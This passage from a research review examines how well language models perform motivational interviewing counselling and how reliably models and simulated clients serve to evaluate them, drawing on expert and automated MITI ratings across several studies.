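| GPT-4 Turbo, one instruction | 2.54 | 2.87 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, structured prompt | 3.42 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.12 | 3.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt | 3.42 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.25 |

The structured prompt raised scores by 0.8 to 1.1 points on every measure except softening sustain talk, which rose by 0.3. The 2025 version reported that smaller gain as significant, but it fell just short of significance in the 2026 analysis (p = 0.051). With the same prompt, the two models did not differ significantly.

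The prompt helped considerably, but the counselling was still not good. With the prompt, both models' relational scores work out at 3.1 to 3.2, below the 3.5 needed for "fair", and their technical scores at 3.3 to 3.4, which is fair. The experts criticised shallow reflections that stayed close to the client's words and a directive, evaluative manner. Kiuchi and colleagues suggest that the model met the two-reflection rule mainly by paraphrasing, since the prompt called for a new nuance each time but gave little guidance on what kind. They did not count behaviours, so the models' actual ratio is unknown.

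The study also had no human counsellor for comparison, so we can't tell whether these experts are strict markers who would have given a competent colleague 3.5.

### When a model does the marking

Many tests of model counsellors use another model to score the sessions, because trained coders are slow and expensive. In the 2026 version, Kiuchi and colleagues had four models score each session three times on each measure. These are the averages across all three counsellors.

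| Measure | Experts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 3.13 | 3.03 | 3.24 | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Softening sustain talk | 3.14 | 4.07 | 4.13 | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Partnership | 2.75 | 2.73 | 3.12 | 3.51 | 3.21 |
| Empathy | 2.84 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 3.82 | 3.53 |
| Overall quality | 2.95 | 4.12 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.88 |

All four raters scored overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did, and softening sustain talk 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. Claude Opus 4.8 was within a tenth of a point of the experts on cultivating change talk and partnership. The 2025 version used OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored overall quality about 1.5 to 2 points above the experts but did not differ significantly from them on cultivating change talk, partnership or empathy. The newer models therefore overrate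 overall quality only slightly less than the models used a year earlier.

Subtracting 1.5 points from every model rating would not correct the errors, because they also change which version ranks higher. For overall quality, the experts rated GPT-4 Turbo higher with the structured prompt (3.22) than with one instruction (2.39). GPT-5.5 rated the one-instruction version higher (4.61 to 4.14), as did Claude Fable 5 (4.44 to 3.97), and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the two almost equally. A developer who chose between the prompts by GPT-5.5's overall rating would have picked the one the experts thought clearly worse. On partnership, all four model raters had the order right, although Gemini 3.5 Flash exaggerated the difference, giving 1.50 and 4.42 where the experts gave 2.09 and 3.20.

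The raters' reasons for their scores help explain this. They often credited respectful wording, an orderly structure and quick movement towards a plan in sessions where the experts saw premature advice and missed chances to deepen change talk. Claude Opus 4.8 most consistently raised the same concerns as the experts.

The intraclass correlation between a rater's repeated scores was 0.90 to 0.95 for partnership, but only 0.33 to 0.66 for softening sustain talk. Even perfectly consistent scores can still differ from the experts' scores. GPT-5.5 gave GPT-4 Turbo with the structured prompt a 4 for both partnership and empathy in every session and every run, while the experts' scores averaged 3.20 for partnership and 3.12 for empathy.

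The experts' scores are a shaky standard, because the experts did not practise scoring together beforehand and some were co-authors. Agreement between any two experts was low, with an intraclass correlation of 0.20 to 0.26 on most measures and 0.03 on softening sustain talk. Averaging reduces this noise, and by the usual formula the mean of nine experts (about the number who scored each session) would have a reliability of roughly 0.7 on most measures, but only about 0.2 on softening sustain talk. Reliability was lower on that measure because the simulated clients hardly resisted, which left little sustain talk to soften. Experts rated the clients' naturalness 4.65 out of 10 and called them compliant, formal and repetitive. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore treat the panel as a professional comparison, not as an error-free answer key. The raters scored overall quality higher than the experts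 did, by a margin too large and too uniform for noise among the experts to explain. Their higher scores on softening sustain talk are harder to interpret.

### How automated raters compare with coders elsewhere

Models do better at classifying individual remarks, a more mechanical task, than at the global impressions Kiuchi and colleagues tested. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) describes AutoMISC, which prompts a model to split each message into separate thoughts and give each a code from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), the older and more detailed scheme. The best version, which used GPT-4.1, chose among 19 codes for the counsellor and 17 for the client, and agreed with human labels on 70% of 821 remarks.

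AutoMISC's macro F1 score was much lower, at about 0.4 for both speakers. F1 is high only if a system finds most examples of a code and seldom applies it wrongly. The macro version averages over codes, giving each the same weight however rare it is. AutoMISC therefore handled common codes well and many rare ones badly. When Ali merged the codes into six broad groups for the counsellor and three for the client, F1 rose to 0.80 and 0.87.

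The 70% is probably a little high, since Ali refined the prompts against the same human labels later used to test them. On the AnnoMI transcripts, AutoMISC's agreement with the expert codes for client talk had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.51, which is close to how well human coders agree. *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models* (Lim, Jung and Kim, 2025) found a kappa of 0.53 for GPT-4o on client talk in the same collection, where the human coders' agreement with one another was 0.47. Other models scored lower, with GPT-4 at 0.42, Llama 3 70B at 0.30 and the small Gemma 7B at 0.15.

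AutoMISC also gives some evidence about which counts reflect counselling quality. Ali ran it on 258 demonstration sessions that experts had labelled good or poor. The share of the counsellor's behaviour that was consistent with MI predicted the label correctly for 87% of sessions, and the reflection-to-question ratio alone did so for 70%. Always guessing "good" would have been right for 60%. So the ratio, on which models have some of their largest leads over people, was a poor guide to quality. The share of MI-consistent behaviour worked much better because the poor demonstrations were full of lecturing and warnings. But it barely distinguishes models from one another, because they rarely lecture in this way when prompted to use MI.

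*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement between model and human scores. One model played a trainee, another played a patient, a third scored the session and a fourth wrote feedback. The scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, used nine global ratings adapted from the MITI and MISC for MI sessions, and eleven for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Its scores had an intraclass correlation with the average human rating of 0.96 for MI and 0.93 for CBT. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.87 for MI and 0.77 for CBT.

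These results don't show that the model rates better than people. An average of 16 raters has less noise than any one of them, so anything that tracks the common opinion will agree with the average more than individuals agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compared model and expert ratings of emotional support, warns against concluding from this that the model is the better rater. Kamaleddin and colleagues also made the fairer comparison, between each person and the mean of the others, and the median was 0.94 for MI and 0.88 for CBT, so the model was about as good as a typical member of the panel.

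The panel was mostly untrained. Three of the 16 raters were physicians who had used MI and CBT in practice. The researchers recruited the other 13 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required them to have English as a first language. The sessions were also easy to tell apart, because the trainee was prompted to act as a novice, an intermediate or an expert. For MI, the novices averaged 1.18 out of 5 and the experts 3.57. Almost any sensible rater would put these in the same order, and a wide spread in scores raises an intraclass correlation.

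Kamaleddin and colleagues also checked the scorer on AnnoMI, where it correctly classified 91.7% of sessions as high or low quality. Since 110 of the 133 sessions were labelled high quality, always answering "high" would have been right 83% of the time. The scorer recognised 18 of the 23 low-quality sessions. The labels came from the titles and descriptions of the original videos, so even a perfect result would show only that the scorer can recognise demonstrations of poor counselling.

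Automated raters are not always more generous than people. *PsychAgent* (2026) compared Gemini 3 with two human raters over 2,088 ratings of counselling sessions and found that Gemini's average scores were very slightly lower than either person's. Gemini also agreed with each person (0.77 and 0.88) more than the two people agreed with each other (0.68). But all three gave 4 or 5 about 80% of the time, and scores that are mostly high do little to separate good counsellors from adequate ones.

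Across health care more widely, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between models' and experts' scores from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The low correlations were mostly in open-ended counselling and clinical writing. Correlation also doesn't show whether a model scores too generously. A model that gave every session 1.5 points more than an expert did would still correlate perfectly with that expert.

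### Behaviours that seldom occur

Confronting clients and persuading them without permission are the two behaviours that count against a counsellor. They are among the most important behaviours to detect but also among the hardest to score reliably, mainly because competent counsellors rarely do them.

*Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, August 2026) used two practice sessions in Spanish from a Colombian school programme, in which certified facilitators talked to a chatbot that played an adolescent. Two experienced facilitators and GPT-4.1 separately coded all 72 of the counsellors' messages.

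| Behaviour | Messages coded by each person | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between GPT-4.1 and each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 14 and 14 | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Open questions | 21 and 22 | 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Affirmations | 13 and 11 | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 12 and 13 | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 4 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.79 |
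| Complex reflections | 4 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Confronting | 0 and 1 | 0.00 | none and 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 rated common behaviours about as well as a person did. It found no complex reflections, which is worrying in a rater of counselling skill, but there were only three or four to find.

The row for confronting shows why these figures are so uninformative. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. One person coded a single message as confronting and the other coded none, so they agreed on 71 of 72 messages, or 98.6%. Because one coder never used the code, the agreement expected by chance is also 98.6%, which makes kappa zero. If the second coder had also coded that message as confronting, kappa would have been 1. At a rate of one in 72, a researcher would need more than 2,000 messages to collect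 30 examples.

Persuading without permission is also hard to code because the client may have given permission subtly, several turns before the advice. Ali found that early versions of AutoMISC missed such permission, and added an instruction to reason about permission before choosing a code.

Researchers can make up for the shortage of bad sessions by creating them on purpose, as Jha and colleagues did with 15 transcripts and Kamaleddin and colleagues did with their novice trainees. This gives little assurance that the scores catch the lapses that matter in practice, such as a warm, well-phrased reply that tells the client what to do.

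### Do clients of high scorers do better?

Agreement between raters shows that they apply a scale in the same way, but not that the scale measures something that helps clients. In *Rolling With Resistance*, two automated raters scored how far single replies kept the client's goal in view, and their agreement was 0.73. Agreement among three people with counselling training averaged 0.13, and one of them consistently disagreed with the other two. The automated raters may have agreed more because they judged better, or only because they share the same habits.

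Jha and colleagues assume that fidelity is associated with effectiveness. They cite the 2014 pooled analysis by Magill and colleagues as evidence of a causal link, though that analysis found only small correlations.

Studies of whether human counsellors' MITI scores predict their clients' later behaviour have had mixed results. *Intervention Fidelity of Telephone Motivational Interviewing* scored 409 recorded calls with 232 Dutch adults and followed them for 47 weeks. Clients whose counsellors had a higher percentage of MI-adherent responses improved more in physical activity (a small effect) and in eating fruit (a medium effect). But clients whose counsellors scored higher on "spirit", an overall rating of the counsellor's MI, made less progress in eating vegetables. The vegetable result may be a chance finding, because the statistical method dropped weak predictors one at a time, which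 tends to leave some chance findings behind. Moyers and colleagues later removed the percentage of MI-adherent responses from the MITI manual, although it had predicted improvement in this study.

The most direct evidence about a model counsellor comes from Ali's analysis of two versions of a chatbot that talked to smokers, 106 with one version and 93 with the other. AutoMISC scored the transcripts, and Ali compared the scores with the change in each smoker's confidence about quitting a week later. Neither the reflection-to-question ratio (correlations of 0.10 and −0.04) nor the share of MI-consistent behaviour (0.01 and 0.05) was related to that change. The share could hardly have been, because it was 99% in both versions and barely varied. The ratio did vary, and smokers rated the version with the higher ratio (1.7 against 0.9) as less empathic (36 out of 50 against 42). That version chose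 a technique before writing each reply, which Ali thinks may have made it less fluent, so the higher ratio may not be the cause of the lower ratings.

The client's own words were somewhat more closely related to gains in confidence. Ali gave each of the smoker's remarks a value from −2 for strong sustain talk to +2 for strong change talk, and measured how steeply the values rose during the conversation. A steeper rise correlated with a larger gain in confidence, at 0.28 in one version and 0.20 in the other, where the result was just short of statistical significance. Both correlations are weak, and a smoker who gains confidence may still not quit. But models now code client speech, which the MITI leaves out, about as consistently as people do, so a test of a model counsellor could report this measure alongside the MITI scores with little extra work.

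## How simulated clients differ from real ones

A client's responses are useful evidence about the counsellor only if the client reacts roughly as a person would. Many tests of model counsellors use another language model as the client, and these simulated clients tend to agree too easily. They describe their problems without coaxing, accept the counsellor's view of them and become ready to change within a few minutes, so a poor counsellor can get good results with them.

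### Playing a client from a profile

Researchers use simulated clients because live sessions are expensive and put real clients at risk, and because the client in a fixed transcript cannot react to the model. A simulated client can also bring the same problem to every counsellor in a test. Jha and colleagues still preferred fixed transcripts because earlier studies had found that clients played by models were unrealistically agreeable.

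Researchers usually simulate a client by putting a written profile into a model's instructions, telling the model to stay in character, and letting it answer the counsellor. Zhu and colleagues give an example profile of a smoker who has ten cigarettes a day, lights the first within half an hour of waking, and tried to quit in the past week. The smoker is stressed by work and childcare, wants to be a healthier parent, relies on cigarettes for immediate relief, and would consider one smoke-free break a day.

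These clients give in so easily partly because developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compliance* that instructions to be difficult only mask this tendency. The clients also give in because the model has the whole profile from the first message. A person who smokes to cope with a bad marriage may take half an hour to mention the marriage, but a model that has just read about it tends to bring it up sooner.

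Even students playing clients spend more of a chat exploring the problem than a model does. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) compares 64 German text chats in which one student counselled another who was playing a client with 74 chats in which students counselled Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, on the same case studies. A classifier labelled each sentence. The students playing clients used 59% of their sentences to explore the problem, compared with 45% for the model. The model used more of its sentences on solutions (18% against 11%) and on saying goodbye (12% against 6%).

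The counsellors also steered or organised the conversation less with the model (12% of their sentences, compared with 23% with a human partner) and spent more time clarifying facts. Some of this may be due to the students, since the groups were not identical. But it suggests that counts of a counsellor's behaviours depend partly on the client.

Professionals can find a simulated client convincing even when its language differs from a real client's. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* (Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues, 2025), 16 mental-health professionals counselled two characters played by GPT-4, one anxious and one depressed. In 14 of 15 sessions with the anxious character, the professional judged its story coherent and convincing. The researchers also compared the wording of the sessions with that of real sessions from an online chat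 service. Three of eight kinds of word linked to anxiety, including negations and words about family, appeared at a different rate, as did four of nine kinds linked to depression. Because there were only two characters, some of these differences may come from their particular stories.

### How Evoke-Sim works

Zhu and colleagues built a simulated client, Evoke-Sim, to fix both problems, and tested whether the choice of client changes how a counsellor is evaluated. Evoke-Sim covers only evoking, one of the four tasks of motivational interviewing.

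The profiles come from transcripts of an earlier study in which the researchers' chatbot, MIBot, counselled real smokers. GPT-5.2 turned each transcript into a list of background facts, reasons to quit, barriers to quitting, and next steps the smoker was willing to consider. The team discarded incomplete profiles, which left 83.

A simulated client then moves through three stages in a fixed order, and leaves if the counsellor handles a stage badly.

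| Stage | What moves the client on | What makes the client leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence | The client has voiced at least one reason to quit and one barrier | This takes more than ten client turns, or the counsellor keeps pushing for next steps or a commitment |
| Change talk | The change score reaches 3 | The change score falls to the client's lower limit, or the counsellor keeps pushing |
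| Commitment | The client commits to quitting after discussing next steps, which is the session's goal | The change score falls to the client's lower limit |

The change score is the number of remarks in favour of quitting minus the number against, over the client's last ten turns. If seven of the ten favour quitting, two oppose it and one is neutral, the score is 5. The lower limit is between −3 and −6, and is closer to −6 when the real smoker was more ready, confident and keen to quit.

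Other rules control what the client reveals. At the start, the model playing the client can see only the background facts. A separate program adds a reason to the model's instructions when the counsellor asks about reasons, or a barrier when the counsellor asks about barriers, with at most one added per turn. A counsellor who asks for three or more kinds of information at once gets nothing new. Next steps stay hidden until the third stage. If the counsellor confronts the client or persuades without permission, the client either refuses to answer or repeats a barrier it has already mentioned.

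### How the choice of client changed the verdict

Zhu and colleagues tested three counsellors with Evoke-Sim and with an ordinary simulated client that had the same profiles in full from the start. One counsellor had instructions to be persuasive and confrontational, the opposite of MI. The second was MIBot, and the third, MI-Evoke, was MIBot with extra information from inside the simulator. GPT-5.2 played every client and counsellor and gave the MITI ratings.

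| Counsellor | Reached the goal, ordinary client | Reached the goal, Evoke-Sim | Cultivating change talk, ordinary client | Cultivating change talk, Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 3.94 | 1.06 |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% | 4.93 | 3.90 |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 4.90 | 4.94 |

The ordinary simulated client committed to quitting smoking in 89% of its conversations with a counsellor instructed to break the rules of motivational interviewing (MI). A test that relied on this client would have found almost no difference between that counsellor and MIBot, which is evidence that an agreeable client can hide bad counselling.

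The simulated client also affected the MITI ratings. The confrontational counsellor scored 3.94 for cultivating change talk with the ordinary client, just under the 4 that counts as good, but 1.06 with Evoke-Sim. Its behaviour hardly differed, with about 0.7 confronting or persuading remarks per turn of conversation in both cases. The automated rater had apparently scored the counsellor higher because the client was willing to change, which is against the MITI manual's instructions to coders.

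MI-Evoke scored 99% using the simulator's own running record of the conversation, including the client's stage, to choose its techniques. No counsellor has this information about a real person, so the score does not show that a chatbot can do nearly perfect MI. It does show that Evoke-Sim's goal is reachable, so the low scores of the other two were not inevitable.

MIBot's 23% is harder to interpret. MIBot drew out mixed feelings in every conversation but then tended to stay with the difficulties, bringing out 90% of the barriers in the clients' profiles and only 32% of the reasons to quit. Yet a larger share of its reflections were complex than MI-Evoke's (96% against 86%), and it made more reflections per question (0.90 against 0.63). Ranking the two counsellors by these behaviour counts would therefore have reversed the order Evoke-Sim gave.

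Evoke-Sim may be too strict. Zhu and colleagues kept only smokers whose conversations with MIBot contained at least one next step they would consider. When Evoke-Sim played these smokers, MIBot drew out only 13% of the same next steps. The real sessions could go on to planning, which explains some of the gap, but the simulated smokers were also much more guarded than the real ones had been with the same chatbot. The main results do not include the share of real smokers who met Evoke-Sim's goal, which would be the most useful number for judging whether 23% or 94% is closer to the truth.

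The simulator also has MI theory built in. Its clients always react badly to confrontation, whereas the pooled studies of human sessions found only a weak link between such behaviour and less change talk (−.17). Evoke-Sim can therefore test whether a counsellor does what MI theory recommends, but not whether the theory is right about how people respond.

### Invented facts

Simulated clients also make things up. Zhu and colleagues had a model check each client turn in conversations with MIBot for facts missing from the client's profile or, for Evoke-Sim, from the part of the profile the client could see so far. Such facts appeared in 7% of the real smokers' turns, 55% of the ordinary simulated client's turns and 47% of Evoke-Sim's.

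The comparison is a little unfair to the simulated clients. The real smokers' profiles summarised what they had said in the same conversations, so the two were almost certain to match. A simulated smoker who is asked "What does your partner think?" but whose profile mentions no partner must either invent something or dodge the question. Such inventions may do no harm, but a client that makes up a reason to quit gives the counsellor material that was not in the profile, and the counsellor may then succeed with a client who was meant to be harder to persuade. Evoke-Sim's rules reduced the inventions by only eight percentage points, so controlling what a model can see does not stop it from inventing details.

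### Keeping a client in character

Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), from the group that built the CAMI counsellor, had earlier developed a simulator that dealt with the same weakness differently. In *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, they identified four ways in which simulated clients depart from their profiles. The clients become motivated for the wrong reason, drop beliefs they are supposed to hold, accept plans they should reject, and are too receptive to the counsellor.

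Before each reply, their simulator checks whether the counsellor has touched on the particular reason that would motivate this client to change. If not, the client stays unwilling to consider changing. The simulator then picks an action, such as denying the problem, hesitating, blaming someone or giving information. It bases the choice on a model's judgement of what fits the conversation and on how often clients in the AnnoMI transcripts took that action at the same stage and level of receptivity. Finally, it chooses a fact from the client's profile, if the action needs one, and writes the reply.

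The researchers built 86 clients from AnnoMI sessions and had each one talk to a counsellor three times. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, simulated both the clients and the counsellor.

| Client | Receptivity, out of 5 | Motivated by the 20th turn | Average turns to become motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told only the problem | 4.42 | 100% | 7 |
| Model with a full profile | 4.12 | 96% | 10 |
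| Yang and colleagues' simulator | 3.32 | 69% | 19 |
| AnnoMI clients | 3.27 | 48% | 28 |

The simulated clients matched the AnnoMI clients' average receptivity almost exactly, but they were persuaded sooner. The simulator was also much better at playing a client of a chosen type than a simpler method that listed the profile and the possible actions in one prompt. The researchers set the receptivity of four clients to low, middle or high. Experts rated the simulator's versions 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3 out of 5 for receptivity, and the simpler method's 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0.

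Experts also rated how much the clients in a few sessions resembled real people. Yang and colleagues' simulator averaged 3.16 out of 5, compared with 2.38 and 2.50 for the two simpler methods and 4.72 for the human clients in AnnoMI. The experts were co-authors and the sample covered only six clients, but the order is plausible and the gap between the best simulator and the human clients is large.

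Most of those human clients, however, were played by actors. According to the appendix, AnnoMI consists of transcribed YouTube videos that demonstrate MI. A demonstration has to show the method working, so its client may well agree to change faster than a real patient would. If so, the gap between simulated and real clients is even larger than the measured one.

### Following a real client's path

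*PsyCLIENT* avoids this problem by taking its client behaviour from real counselling. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 324 long Chinese online counselling sessions and reduced each client turn to an anonymous summary and one or more of 12 labels, such as confirming, defending or expressing confusion. They then combined these sequences with 120 invented profiles. At each turn, a model writes what the client in the profile would say while behaving as the real client did at that point, for example by becoming defensive.

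Twenty counsellors talked to four versions of the simulated client and rated the authenticity of each out of 7. The version with only a profile scored 4.50. Adding the summaries, which tell the model what to talk about, raised the score to 4.82. Adding the behaviour labels instead raised it to 5.11, and the full system scored 5.64.

In another test, 24 counsellors read five-turn excerpts and guessed whether the client was a person or a model. They correctly identified the full system's excerpts as a model's only 5% of the time, which Qiu and colleagues call a confusion rate of about 95%. The counsellors readily spotted the simulated clients that had only a profile, so they were not taking every excerpt for human. GPT-4o, which did the same task as an automated judge, was biased towards judging clients human. It recognised at least 98% of the human clients but no more than about 7% of any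 kind of simulated client.

Five turns are too few to show whether a client changes in a believable way over a session. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) criticises the simulator's fixed sequence for restricting the strategies a counsellor can try. The client's defensiveness at turn 14 comes from a different conversation, so a good counsellor and a bad one would get much the same reaction. The prompt does let the client depart from the sequence when the counsellor's question demands it. The fixed sequence is useful for giving trainees an equal challenge, the purpose Qiu and colleagues have most in mind, but it has much the same weakness as a frozen transcript for testing whether a model counsellor can change a client's mind.

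### Resistance that depends on trust

In *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026), the simulated client reveals more as the counsellor earns its trust. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and rises or falls by a quarter or half a point after each exchange. Each fact in the client's profile has a trust threshold. Early on, the client will mention trouble getting out of bed, but it will reveal a childhood rejection only when trust is high. If the counsellor approaches a painful subject too soon, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back.

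The researchers compared their simulator, PatientAct, with three others, including Yang and colleagues', on 40 situations involving depression or anxiety. GPT-4o played all the clients, and people with a background in psychology rated 80 of the conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. PatientAct scored 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and Yang and colleagues' simulator came last with 2.83. Part of the reason may be that Yang and colleagues designed their simulator for people with a behaviour to change, whereas the counsellor in this test had instructions not to push for a resolution. Its clients cooperated with every reflection, ran out of things to say and ended up repeating thanks and goodbyes.

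Sabour and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. When they put the whole profile back into the prompt, ratings for the quality of the client's resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78. This supports the idea that giving a model the whole profile makes it reveal too much, regardless of its other instructions.

GPT-5.4 also rated the conversations, but its ratings were a poor guide to the human ones. It gave Yang and colleagues' simulator the highest rating for resistance. When the researchers removed the step that decides the client's emotional reaction and behaviour, GPT-5.4's ratings rose on all five measures while the human ratings fell on all five. A team relying on GPT-5.4's ratings would have chosen the less realistic client and perhaps used it to test counsellors.

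Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, instead of changing its instructions. The training data was 1,849 counselling sessions in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had rewritten some client replies so that the client resisted. Experts then scored samples of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and replies for a further round of training. The rewriting was necessary because public collections of counselling sessions contain little resistance. Privacy rules and careful selection tend to remove awkward moments. But the rewriting meant that Qwen3-8B learned resistance largely from examples written by another model, with at most one main episode per session.

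### How long sessions run, and who does the talking

Sessions with simulated clients also differ from recorded ones in their exchange and word counts. In the table, the figures for Jha and colleagues are medians and the others are averages. For Rudolph and colleagues, two messages count as one exchange, and the word counts combine both speakers.

| Sessions | Who the client was | Exchanges | Words per counsellor turn | Words per client turn |
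|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, clinic recordings | Patients, speaking | 64 | 11 | 19 |
| Hu and colleagues, AnnoMI sample | Mostly actors, speaking | 58 | 24 | 21 |
| Jha and colleagues, written sessions | Characters in a script | 12 | 20 | 25 |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Students playing clients, typing | about 19 | 25 (both) | 25 (both) |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | about 20 | 29 (both) | 29 (both) |
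| Hu and colleagues, simulations | Two researchers, typing | 17–19 | 44–52 | 11–15 |

In Hu and colleagues' simulations, people were the clients and models were the counsellors. Their sessions were less than a third as long as the AnnoMI ones, so the short length cannot be due to a model playing the client. The main cause is probably typing. When Rudolph and colleagues' students typed to each other, with no model involved, they also had only about 19 exchanges. In speech, "okay" and "yeah" each take up a turn, and people rarely type them. Jha and colleagues' written sessions have 12 exchanges for a different reason. The researchers composed them to give the counsellor plenty of chances to use MI and had no reason to include the filler of a real conversation.

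The length of a counsellor's turns depends mostly on who is counselling. Hu and colleagues' models wrote about twice as much per turn as the AnnoMI counsellors. The three best models in the Bengaluru benchmark also wrote far more than the psychiatrist, and the patients' words were identical, so the client cannot have caused that difference.

Translation affects the word counts but not the number of exchanges. Hu and colleagues translated the AnnoMI sessions from English into Chinese, and Jha and colleagues translated the recordings that were not in English. Translation can lengthen or shorten a sentence, and Chinese has no spaces between words, so comparing lengths within a study is safer than comparing them between studies. Hu and colleagues warn that language, topic and the difference between speech and typing may account for part of the gap.

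Each speaker's share of the words is a more reliable comparison. In the clinic recordings, patients said about 1.8 words for every word the psychiatrist said, and in the AnnoMI sample clients produced nearly half the words. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, clients produced only about a fifth. These clients were again people, but they were working from a short profile, with no real experiences behind it to talk about. Using human actors therefore does not guarantee a realistic session.

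Only Rudolph and colleagues' comparison used typed sessions and human counsellors for both real and simulated clients, so the main difference was whether a person or a model played the client. The simulated sessions had nearly the same number of exchanges and only slightly longer messages, but the model disclosed its problems sooner and moved on to solutions. The agreeableness of simulated clients is therefore hard to detect from session length.

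Short sessions also make some faults in a counsellor harder to see. Nguyen and colleagues found that ratings of untracked conversations fell between 30 and 100 turns, and GPT-4o's worst advice to Oster's actors came late in 45-minute sessions. A test that stops after 17 exchanges may end before either problem appears.

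## Do the findings hold in Chinese?

Most of the tests described so far were in English. Jha and colleagues' ten models included two from China, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 32B, but they replied to English transcripts. No published study appears to have used the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code to score whole Chinese sessions held by a general-purpose model. Hu and colleagues, at Peking University, came closest, applying the MITI to Chinese sessions held by small models the team had trained for the task. Other Chinese studies have tested general-purpose models, including DeepSeek-R1, but with different rating scales.

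People in China already talk to these models about their troubles. Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI*, a magazine report, quotes a therapist in Wuhan who finds that most clients have discussed their feelings with an AI before the session starts. It also reports that over a million people in China hold a counselling certificate, but only a fraction practise long term.

### A counsellor trained on rewritten dialogues

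Hardly any transcripts of motivational interviewing (MI) exist in Chinese, so Hu and colleagues created some. GPT-4 graded samples from five public collections of Chinese counselling dialogues, and the team used the two highest-scoring collections. In early 2025 GPT-4 rewrote 2,040 of those dialogues in the style of MI, following a prompt that described MI's four tasks and main techniques. Human reviewers then removed replies that were incoherent, unsafe or clearly contrary to MI.

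The team fine-tuned three small open models on 2,000 of the dialogues, meaning it trained them further on examples of the task. The models were Baichuan2-7B-Chat, ChatGLM-4-9B-Chat and a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B, all released between December 2023 and mid-2024.

A first check used the 40 remaining dialogues. BLEU-4, a score for how many four-word runs two texts share, rose from about 2 to about 6 out of 100 after the training. Because GPT-4 had written the replies used for comparison, this shows only that the models now wrote more like GPT-4.

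The main test used the MITI. Two researchers played clients and held ten sessions with each model. For comparison, the team randomly selected 30 sessions from AnnoMI, the collection of English demonstration videos, and translated them into Chinese. Two graduate students scored all 60 sessions without being told which counsellors were human.

| Measure | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM-4 | Llama 3 | Human counsellors |
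|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Relational score | 3.61 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Complex reflections | 31% | 24% | 26% | 37% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

The models' global scores were about the same as the human counsellors'. The models did worse on reflections, and none of the four, including the human counsellors, reached the threshold for fair, which is 40% complex reflections.

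This is nearly the reverse of the Bengaluru result, where 96% to 99% of the best models' reflections were complex. Language is unlikely to explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' models were much smaller and had learned MI from GPT-4's rewriting, and different people did the coding.

The global scores are less informative than they seem. Every model session got exactly 4 for cultivating change talk, and every ChatGLM-4 session got exactly 4 on all four ratings. Ratings that never vary cannot distinguish good sessions from middling ones. The human sessions did vary, with standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.1, probably in part because about one in six AnnoMI sessions demonstrates poor counselling on purpose. A random 30 would normally include about five of these, which would lower the human average. The models would have compared less favourably with competent counsellors alone.

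The coders were also still learning. After their training, their global scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.84) than with the trainer's reference scores (0.64 and 0.65). Nobody scored the three models on the MITI before fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning improved their MI or whether they could already do as well.

### How often the models persuaded

Hu and colleagues conclude that their models were good at avoiding behaviours that go against MI. They base this on the ratio of MI-adherent behaviours, which Moyers and colleagues had dropped from the manual. The ratio was 72% to 78% for the models and 73% for the human counsellors, but it stays the same if a counsellor does twice as much affirming and twice as much persuading. The counts per session look different after adjusting for session length, because the human sessions had about three times as many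 exchanges.

| | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM-4 | Llama 3 | Human counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading without permission, per session | 3.83 | 2.30 | 3.40 | 1.57 |
| Exchanges per session | 18.30 | 17.40 | 18.90 | 57.93 |
| Persuading per 100 exchanges | 20.9 | 13.2 | 18.0 | 2.7 |
| Multiple of the human rate | 7.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 1 |

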